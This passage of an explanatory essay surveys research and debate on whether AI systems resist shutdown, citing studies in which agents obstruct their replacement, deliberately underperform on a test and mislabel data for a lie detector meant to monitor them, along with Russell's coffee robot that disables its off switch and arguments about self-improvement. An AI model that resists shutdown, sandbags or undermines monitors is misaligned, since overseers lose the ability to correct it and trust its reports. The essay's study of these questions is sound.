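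In the newest large test, from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues had a simulated person give an AI agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios, and the agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the 6,944 episodes. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates, at 61%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest.

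The definition behind these figures is deliberately broad. Zhang and colleagues count anything that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason, and they include agents that protest and then comply. In 43% of its cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human. This counts as delay because the human had already delegated the decision, but most people wouldn't call an employee ruthless for asking her boss to decide whether to abolish her job. Zhang and colleagues accept that deferring can be reasonable. However, most cases in the study were more serious than a brief protest, and in 70% of all cases the human didn't get the outcome they needed.

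#### Instructions

Some models resisted replacement after people had told them to put another goal first. Quanta Magazine describes one such test, which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, took as evidence that models want to survive. Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered, then let it find out that the company no longer wanted that goal and was therefore replacing it. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that it had to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He may be right, but survival would then be a means to the assigned goal, so the test doesn't show that the chatbot wanted survival for its own sake.

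Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026). Several of the models sometimes acted against a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown, and on where that instruction appeared. Surprisingly, the models obeyed less when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

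Migliarini and colleagues mention critics who think the models in an earlier version of this work may have faced conflicting instructions. If a prompt includes both an instruction to finish a task and permission to interrupt it, the priority may be unclear. Researchers can test this by removing the conflict, either by stating that shutdown takes priority or by scheduling it for after the task. If the resistance then stops, a wish to survive isn't needed to explain it. Schlatter and colleagues found that stronger instructions reduced resistance in most of the models they tested but didn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which the threat of replacement alone produced misbehaviour.

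Training can give a model an instruction that nobody has written down. According to Chin, researchers at Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments, have suggested that training on mathematics and programming may partly explain the results. This training rewards models mainly for reaching the right answer, so they may learn to work around obstacles. A model with this habit would treat shutdown much as it treats a missing file. This explanation doesn't assume a fear of death, and it agrees with Karpathy's view that these systems are driven to collect task rewards.

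#### Roles

Migliarini and colleagues tested how much a model's recommendation depends on the role it is given. They gave 23 models test scores for two AI systems, one already in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model decided whether to make the switch twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. If the improvement justified the trouble of switching, the model should have recommended it in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system and replacing it when playing the candidate.

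Across 1,000 scenarios, most models reversed themselves in this way more than 40% of the time. As the current system, they raised risks and switching costs that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed these concerns when they played the candidate. The researchers also asked models to judge as outsiders. The models' answers as the candidate usually agreed with their answers as outsiders. In the most biased models, the answers given as the current system agreed only weakly with the outsider answers or tended to disagree, so most of the distortion came from the role of the system facing replacement.

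Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself only 3.5% of the time, but it may not have weighed the evidence any better. When Migliarini and colleagues gave models their real names and published test scores, it accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor 89% of the time, but replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. That looks more like brand loyalty than a survival instinct, since Gemini would have been replaced either way. The researchers couldn't tell whether this preference came from what the models had learned about product families or from deliberate training.

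Small changes to the description had large effects. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B reversed itself in 76.6% of cases. This rate fell to 67.9% when the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, to 48.3% when the model was told to put the company's interests above its own, and to 32.1% when it was told that it should accept replacement. For a version that reasoned at length before answering, the rate was 33.2% with the original prompt and 3.2% with the last of these changes. Longer reasoning reduced the bias in other models too, which suggests that the bias is a reflex that thinking can correct. If the models were using their intelligence to pursue a goal, more reasoning might be expected to strengthen the bias. However, longer reasoning may also have helped the models notice that they were taking a test.

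The bias persisted despite an instruction to accept replacement, which Migliarini and colleagues interpret as a sign of something more robust than a failure to follow instructions. But their method does not easily rule out ordinary advocacy. A barrister argues for whichever side hires her, and a model that has learned from job applications and sales brochures may do the same. One could test this by having the model represent another product that the company may replace, such as a payroll program. If it defended that program just as stubbornly, advocacy could explain the bias without any concern for its own survival.

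#### The model's own fate

Zhang and colleagues built pairs of scenarios with the same decision but different losses. In one pair, a company planned a cost cut that would remove either the agent itself or an ordinary piece of software. The agents obstructed the cut in 51% of episodes when it would remove them and in 64% when it would remove the software. In another pair, agents had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory. They resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. On their own, these results would give little reason to talk about self-preservation.

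The other two pairs had different results. Some agents labelled conversations to train a lie detector. They mislabelled deceptive conversations in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Other agents took a short knowledge test. They deliberately did badly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. The task was the same within each pair, so the goal of finishing it can't explain the difference.

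The scenarios with altered pressures support the same conclusion. When agents faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of all episodes in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell by roughly half and those citing the agent's fate did not change. Stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, especially as the agents' words matched their actions in only 43% of the episodes with self-preservation. But the reasons changed with the circumstances they referred to, which would be unlikely if they were meaningless.

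So at least some models respond to what will happen to them, apart from their task. Comparing this to an animal's drive to survive may still be wrong. Agents resisted giving up access or computing power most often, in 69% of episodes, while resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine kinds of decision. An animal would presumably rank those dangers differently, though the agents' ranking may not be reliable because some kinds of decision had only two scenarios. Models also act to protect one another. The University of California researchers who studied this thought models might be copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

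The role-play view can explain most of this. The characters in human writing usually care more about their own deaths than about the deletion of someone else's software, so a model playing such a character would respond to its own fate too. One way to check for role-play is to tell the model that the scenario is a test, on the assumption that it would then stop playing the character. The results conflict. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in 55.1% of runs when it had written that it took the events to be real, but in only 6.5% when it had written that it was being tested. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, telling agents about the test only reduced self-preservation from 68% to 60%. Neither result is decisive, because a model could keep playing a role after learning of the test, and a system that really wanted to survive might behave well whenever it thought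 someone was watching.

A better comparison would vary the character and keep the danger the same. The model could face deletion while playing a cheerful monk who accepts death, or a clerk who is about to retire. If its resistance depended on the character, the role-play view would explain it. If it resisted in every role, even those where resistance made no sense, it would be fair to call this a drive. Researchers could also train a model on text without any stories about machines that resist shutdown, and see whether it still resisted. This would be expensive, but it would directly show how much of the behaviour comes from human fiction.

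*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two of the best-known earlier studies, including the one by Lynch and colleagues, and rated their evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. The models could instead have been role-playing or following instructions. The review noted that the studies put models in sudden, dramatic crises, and that in one of them the model could keep its goal only through a harmful act. A model might treat such a scenario as a problem to solve. Neither study looked for slower and quieter behaviour, such as gathering resources long before any threat appeared, which would be better evidence of a lasting goal.

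What language models appear to want may differ from model to model. When Claude Haiku 5.5 faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which it blocked the required outcome fell by 39 percentage points, so its own fate seems to have mattered a good deal. The thinking that Zhang and colleagues could read from Kimi K3 was mostly about the users who depended on it, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to its assigned goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more than any other model, and its behavior barely changed when the researchers lowered any of the eight pressures they tested.

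## How goals unlike human ones can still lead to human-like means

Suppose developers built an AI that had learned nothing from human writing, so it had no stories about rebellious computers to copy and no fear of death picked up from people. It might still resist shutdown, because it couldn't finish its work once it was off. This argument assumes that the machine has a goal, but not that it has a living body or an evolutionary past. It starts from a claim about goals that people on both sides of the debate accept.

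### One premise, opposite lessons

Pinker's case against fearing AI depends on separating intelligence from motives. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He repeated the point in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He observed that jet planes can outfly eagles, but nobody worries that the planes will swoop down and seize our cattle. He suggested that a machine people designed could turn out like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans to eat.

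In 2003, Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that "artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives". He gave two examples of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. One has the top goal of serving humanity and no desire to free itself. The other wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and resists any attempt to change that goal.

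Bostrom's 2012 paper turned the idea into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves out wisdom and morality. "In principle" limits the claim to what is possible, rather than what is likely or easy to build. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

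The thesis also doesn't imply that all goals are equally reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, but Bostrom replies that such a man could still be excellent at planning, and might be very good at getting dentist's appointments on Tuesdays. Similarly, an AI could be very good at working out how to get things done and still miss some moral truth that any fully rational being would act on.

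Pinker concludes that we have no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want conquest, while Bostrom concludes that we can't count on it to be benevolent, humble or scientifically curious. Both conclusions follow if intelligence doesn't determine goals, because we can then infer very little about what a machine wants from how intelligent it is. That thesis allows for altruistic shmoos, paperclip makers and AIs with thoroughly human wants, so it can't show that a model trained on human writing will have alien ones.

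Bostrom illustrates the danger of guessing with a passage by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that a giant bug would too, without considering the bug's mind. People make the same mistake if they expect an AI to want status because humans do, or to lose interest in paperclips once it has a reasonable number. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the fear that an AI would be indifferent to people and kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else.

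Pinker also objects to the worry that an AI told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town to do it. He argues that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means, so a machine that blundered like this would not be very intelligent. He has a good point about misunderstanding, since chatbots already interpret most everyday requests sensibly. But if goals are separate from intelligence, as he also says, a machine whose only goal is to maintain the water level has no conflict to resolve. It could understand that the engineers want to keep the town dry, but this would make no difference unless it also had the goal of doing what they want.

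### Why different goals favour the same means

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. His usual example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, but that adults in his audiences had more difficulty, and some stood up, red in the face, to object.

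The same reasoning applies to resources as well as survival. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, points out that most goals take physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow better results. A chess robot, for example, could use extra computers to search more moves. Omohundro calls tendencies like these to survive and gain resources "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. So he expected them from careless design, but thought careful design could prevent them.

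Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five:

- staying in operation
- keeping its present final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing better technology
- gaining resources

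An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi could benefit from every item on the list. It will calculate more digits if it keeps running, still wants digits, finds a faster method, gets better chips and has more electricity. A person who wants to cure malaria also has reasons to stay alive, stay committed, learn more, use better equipment and raise money. Some of their plans would look alike even though their goals have almost nothing in common.

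The resemblance is limited because people usually also value their lives for their own sake. Bostrom notes that software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI might care little about any particular copy. He suggests that such an AI may care more about preserving its goal than about its own survival. If another computer were running the same program with the same goal, deleting the pi calculator would not set back that goal, whereas few people would accept death because an exact copy of them would live on.

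Bostrom defends the importance of keeping one's goals by comparing it to friendship. A true friend wants to go on caring about you and wouldn't choose to become someone who wanted to hurt you. Likewise, an AI that wants paperclips would expect fewer of them if it came to want something else. But he also describes exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further and argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

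The other items have exceptions too. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and technology or resources may not be worth what it takes to get them. So whether an agent pursues any of these depends on what it would gain and what it would have to give up.

### The coffee calculation

Russell's robot has one job, to fetch a cup of coffee. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 to the robot and a failure 0, and there is a 0.05 chance that someone will switch it off before it arrives. The robot can prevent this, perhaps by disabling its off switch, but doing so uses something worth *c* on the same scale, such as time or battery charge.

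If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

If the robot prevents shutdown, it will certainly deliver the coffee, so its score is 1 − *c*. Preventing shutdown is better whenever 1 − *c* > 0.95, or *c* < 0.05. More generally, if a delivery is worth *V* and the chance of shutdown is *p*, the robot gains by preventing shutdown whenever *c* < *pV*.

Nothing in this calculation stands for fear, ambition or a wish to live. The robot disables the switch for the same reason it would step around a chair. But small changes to the example can reverse the result. The table below assumes that disabling the switch subtracts 0.01 from the value of that choice.

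| Version | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Penalty of 0.10 for disabling the switch | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Chance of shutdown is only 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 10% chance that people catch it interfering and stop it | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Coffee counts only if the person still wants it, and people switch the robot off only when they don't | 0.95 | 0.94 |
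| Shutdown earns as much as a delivery | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The robot prevents shutdown only in the original example, but each of the changes has a weakness. A penalty works only if it covers every way the robot might prevent shutdown. If the designers penalise disabling the switch but not locking the kitchen door, and locking the door also subtracts 0.01, the robot can lock the door and get 0.99 again. The penalty also has to be large enough. If a delivery were worth 10, preventing shutdown would gain the robot 0.5 before deductions, and a penalty of 0.10 would no longer stop it.

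The robot has less to gain by disabling its off switch when people are unlikely to use the switch. But if the robot starts knocking over children on its way to the kitchen, its owner becomes much more likely to shut it down, which gives the robot more to gain by disabling the switch. The threat of getting caught may also deter a more skilful robot less, because it might expect to disable the switch without being caught.

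Changing the objective is a more fundamental fix, but it can also backfire. Suppose the robot gets full credit for shutdown and has a 10% chance of spilling the coffee. Fetching the coffee is then worth about 0.9, while getting someone to switch it off is worth 1, so its best plan might be to annoy its owner until she does. The version in which coffee counts only if the owner still wants it avoids this problem, but it requires the robot to treat a hand on the switch as good evidence that she has changed her mind. If half of all shutdowns were accidents, preventing them would again be worth 0.025.

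The calculation also assumes that the robot, unlike an ordinary coffee machine, can foresee shutdown, knows how to prevent it and picks the option with the best expected score.

### The exchange of 2019

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an argument among several well-known researchers in the comments on Facebook, where LeCun had shared an essay he wrote with Zador. Russell described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between situations by choosing actions and collects rewards. His agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off, but the agent has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button carries no penalty, so the best policy includes pressing it, however small the chance of shutdown. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

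LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He replied that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct, because *V* is then zero, but a standing order for coffee every morning would preserve the reason. He also thought that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave no way of adding new safeguards later. If these measures failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second machine to neutralise it. LeCun expected the second machine to win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That may be true in chess, but stopping an intelligent opponent that can try anything isn't a very specialised task.

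Zador questioned whether switching off the human would be the best plan. People might retaliate, or they might build protector robots armed at least as well as the coffee robot. A robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation could protect itself in other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and said he also wanted to prevent robots that nobody can switch off. He complained that Zador had changed the problem by adding retaliation, since pressing the button was optimal in the model Russell had defined.

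LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate one another? But an orangutan that lives mostly alone would gain little from dominating others and could be injured in a fight, so the coffee calculation would predict that it wouldn't try.

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, then asked why people would build machines that didn't share their values. Russell answered that they do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad side effect and correcting it. He expected machines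 to be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

Facebook's experience supports both sides to some extent. The company chose a bad objective and later replaced it, but its software did not try to stop the engineers. LeCun's remedy depends on people being able to change objectives after something goes wrong. But an agent that expected its goal to be replaced might have a reason to interfere, just as the coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch.

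Yoshua Bengio, who had brought Russell's argument to LeCun's attention, thought the debate depended on whether people could handle the gap between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell didn't want to risk humanity's existence on those odds. Bengio hoped that machines could learn values from people, but he worried that more powerful agents would be better at exploiting mistakes in what they had learned and that those mistakes would do more harm.

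Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence at the time, later judged that the debaters had been badly confused. He thought they should have specified a task environment to represent the real world and said what objectives an AI might have. They could then have discussed how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy, or that an AI would learn to do it. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), instrumental convergence exists when actions differ in their probability of being optimal.

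Turner's criticism explains much of the disagreement between Russell and Zador. Russell described a tiny environment in which interference had no downside, and Zador answered with one in which it was dangerous. Both were right about their own examples, but neither showed which one the real world would resemble. That probably depends on how capable the machine is and how closely people are watching it.

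Turner has since also criticised treating a reward as the system's goal. Rewards change a system during training, but the trained system needn't pursue them. LeCun made a related point in 2019. He said almost no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained a system to meet an objective and it then carried out its task without using that objective. The remark is partly out of date, since today's language-model agents can make plans and change them as they work. But a reward for fetching coffee may still produce an agent that wants coffee, one that wants praise, or one that has only a habit of walking to the kitchen. The coffee calculation applies to whatever the agent actually pursues.

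### Mitchell, Hinton and Di Paolo

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as the argument predicts. If you ask her to get you a cup of coffee, she won't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop her. She thinks the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. She also pointed out that nobody expects Sora, a video generator, to worry about being shut off before it finishes a video, and she thinks we suspect chatbots of such worries because they talk.

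People take small precautions when they fetch coffee, such as bringing money and looking before they cross the road. They stop there because more would take too long, and because they care about many things besides the coffee. Russell's robot would disable an unguarded switch if doing so took little effort, but by the same formula it would not buy up the world's coffee plantations before making one cup. Mitchell's example is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks that every errand would lead a machine to take over the world. It is less reassuring about a machine with only one goal. Mitchell would refuse to lock a colleague in a cupboard to make sure of her coffee because she cares about the colleague, and Russell's robot has no such concern.

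Mitchell mentioned an article by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks that stories about single-minded AI are really about corporations, which may pursue shareholder value whatever the damage. Russell had used the same comparison in 2019 for the opposite purpose. He said that fossil fuel companies, with their fixed objective of profit, had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted the rest of humanity. A corporation is a useful example because it has no hunger or hormones. But its managers have both, and they may want money and status, so we can't infer from it what a system without any human wants would do.

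Hinton is right that an agent could seek survival without anyone giving it that goal, but the coffee calculation doesn't show that any sufficiently intelligent agent would realise it needs to survive. An agent may be able to leave its work to a copy or a successor. It may also expect to finish before anyone switches it off, or find that resisting would do its goal more harm than good. Such an agent could understand the argument and still do nothing to protect itself.

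On the enactive view that Di Paolo defends, survival has to be the core goal, not a subgoal. Quanta Magazine concludes that Hinton's argument fails on this view, but Di Paolo and Hinton are talking about different things. Di Paolo is describing what it would take for a machine to care about its own existence. A coffee robot that protected itself only until it had delivered the coffee wouldn't care in this sense, but it would still disable its off switch.

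A robot that valued survival for its own sake would behave differently from one that valued it only as a means. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars because the trip was too risky. The second kind of robot would go, and would sacrifice itself if that gave the mission its best chance. It would also accept shutdown once its work was done. Di Paolo's kind could be the bigger problem for people who want to be able to switch a machine off, because shutdown would always take away something it valued. The second kind would resist only when shutdown interfered with its job, though for some jobs that might be most of the time.

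### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticizes instrumental convergence. He begins by separating what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it stopped to hoard resources.

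One reply is that a superintelligence could get money and technology at little cost. Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about what the agent wants. This is a fair warning, although a more capable machine would presumably at least take less time and fail less often.

Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He assigns a random number to each way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia wants it. On average, she wants every outcome equally, and she is as likely to want any one of them more than average as less. Knowing how much she wants one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she wants another. When Sia has just two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would save her life.

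With more options or a series of choices, some patterns appear. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance, provided her desires follow a bell curve. A single roll of a die often comes up six, but the average of ten rolls almost never does. In the same way, an act with one certain outcome has a better chance of being her favourite (or her least favourite) than an act that could lead to many outcomes, whose good and bad points tend to cancel out. Mathematically, the spread in how much she might value an act *A* is proportional to

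‖*P*‖ = √(Σ *P*(*W*)²)

where *P*(*W*) is the probability that *A* leads to outcome *W*. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for an even chance between two. Gallow doubts that the pattern supports Bostrom's list, because inventing new technology or making oneself more intelligent would usually make the future harder to predict.

Sia also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. If she can take only one of five prizes, offered one a day, and each is equally likely to be her favourite, there is an 80% chance that she will turn down the first and wait. But this isn't a tendency to protect herself. In one of Gallow's examples, she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. She is more likely to play, because surviving leads to further choices and her random desires give no special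 weight to being alive.

Gallow finds some support for Bostrom's claim about preserving goals. In his example, Sia can keep her desires and choose freely between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

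Gallow stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they still probably won't say 500,000,000. He concludes that the thesis is mostly false but contains some truth, and that finding out what future AI systems will want takes empirical work.

His result is convincing against anyone who predicts catastrophe from complete ignorance about an AI's goals, but it weakens the coffee example only slightly. An agent with random desires is as likely to want an empty cup as a full one, so about half of such agents would have no use for the button. Russell's robot, however, wants the cup full because someone built it that way, and random desires don't describe a machine that already has a goal shutdown would frustrate. Gallow himself says that an AI trained for a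 task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want, and he sets the point aside only to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar reply to Gallow. It treats the chance that humans will override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, so it doesn't need to say which goals are likely. It concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question. The size matters because, as in the coffee calculation, the robot interferes only if being shut down would set back its goal more than preventing the shutdown would. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) agrees with Gallow and argues that predictions of dangerous power-seeking need more substantial assumptions about what AI systems are like, possibly including how engineers build them.

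The word "convergent" can mean several things. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers agents with randomly generated goals that face a choice between two actions. An action is weakly convergent if these agents are at least as likely to choose it as the other, strictly convergent if they are more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if they are certain to. A 51% chance is enough for strict convergence, but a warning that AI will probably seize power needs far more than that. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version, which says that certain means promote an agent's goals, needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. It doubts that the existing accounts, such as making the goal more probable, can support the conclusions that AI is dangerous.

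### Curiosity without pleasure

People explore partly because they enjoy it, as when they do crosswords or read about distant galaxies. Knowledge is also useful for almost any goal. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an intelligent machine would therefore investigate things, but needn't enjoy it.

It could instead calculate the value of information, which is how much better its best decision would be with the information than without it. Suppose the coffee robot has time to try only one of two doors, and knows only that the coffee machine is behind one of them. Its expected score is 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it reads the floor plan first. The floor plan is therefore worth 0.5, and the robot should read it if doing so lowers its score by less than that. If both doors led to a coffee machine, the plan would be worth nothing, though a curious person might want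 to look at it anyway.

Curiosity often pays off in ways that nobody could have calculated. Someone who pokes at an odd patch of soil for no good reason may find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this objection that a machine could learn from such cases that certain oddities are worth a quick look. It might always investigate a strange squawk from the bathroom, but check discoloured ground only when that took little effort. Human instincts are also rough estimates of what is worth investigating, and not especially good ones, since many students find the physics of lightning duller than stories about Thor.

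Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that already explored when it was useful would have no reason to make itself enjoy exploring, as curious humans do. Similarly, opening car doors is useful, but few people would take a pill that made them love doing it. The pill wouldn't help them buy groceries, and they might spend all day opening car doors instead. Chess players protect their pawns without being fond of them, and they would probably play worse if they were.

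Language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people did. GPT-5.4's choice to read astronomy news in its free time is consistent with this. Reading the news doesn't show whether a model enjoys it, but if the model keeps reading when the information can't help with any task, its usefulness doesn't explain the behaviour.

It could take a long time to tell whether an AI explores because it loves novelty or because exploring is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe without repeating any, and an observer could easily think it loved novelty. Once further experiments were no longer worthwhile, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

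Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer has much use for.

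## Whether a system without human interests would pursue transformative projects

An AI would have to become very powerful before it could turn a billion galaxies into cheesecake. The usual account of how this could happen, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965, starts with AI systems that design more intelligent AI systems. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a machine more intelligent than itself, which could then build an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

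Good's reasoning is about whether a machine could design better machines, not whether it would choose to. A chess grandmaster may be able to teach a child to surpass her, and still prefer to spend her evenings gardening. If a lack of human interests would keep an AI from any large project, it should also keep it from designing better machines.

### From AI to AI++

In 2010 Chalmers restated Good's idea with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A defeater, in his terms, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, including people, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The argument runs:

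1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, with the same exception.
3. The step from AI+ to AI++ will also take no more than decades if nothing defeats it.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive within centuries too.

Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Software and the methods for training it are usually extendible, but ordinary human reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

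For the third premise, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence proportionately increases the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The 49th successor would then be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original, if such a figure means anything. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, all the generations together add only about 21%.

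Chalmers counted shrinking returns as a structural obstacle, and added that humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence or might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. He also considered correlation obstacles. For example, AI systems might keep improving at programming without getting much better at science or making peace. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack support and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. If he is right, even an AI that badly wanted a superintelligent successor might never get one.

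The remaining obstacles arise when a system has the capacity but doesn't use it. Chalmers divided them into situational defeaters, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, and motivational defeaters, which include unwillingness and active prevention. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

A motivational defeater could also come from people, who might decide not to build AI+ or might forbid it. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government probably wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

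Designers might make an AI+ disinclined to build successors, which would let people study each generation before permitting the next. Chalmers recommended this for the first systems. He also suggested that an AI+ might be intelligent enough to realise that creating successors was not in its interests. An employee who fears for her job has a reason not to train her replacement, and a machine with human-like interests might likewise not want to build a more intelligent machine. This reverses the argument about disembodied AI, because a machine with no interests at all would have one fewer reason to refuse.

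### Shanahan's argument about the self

Murray Shanahan, who later co-wrote the article on language models as role players, proposed a different defeater in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012). He argued that an AI+ might lose interest in improving itself because it had stopped believing in a self. Satori is the Zen Buddhist term for awakening.

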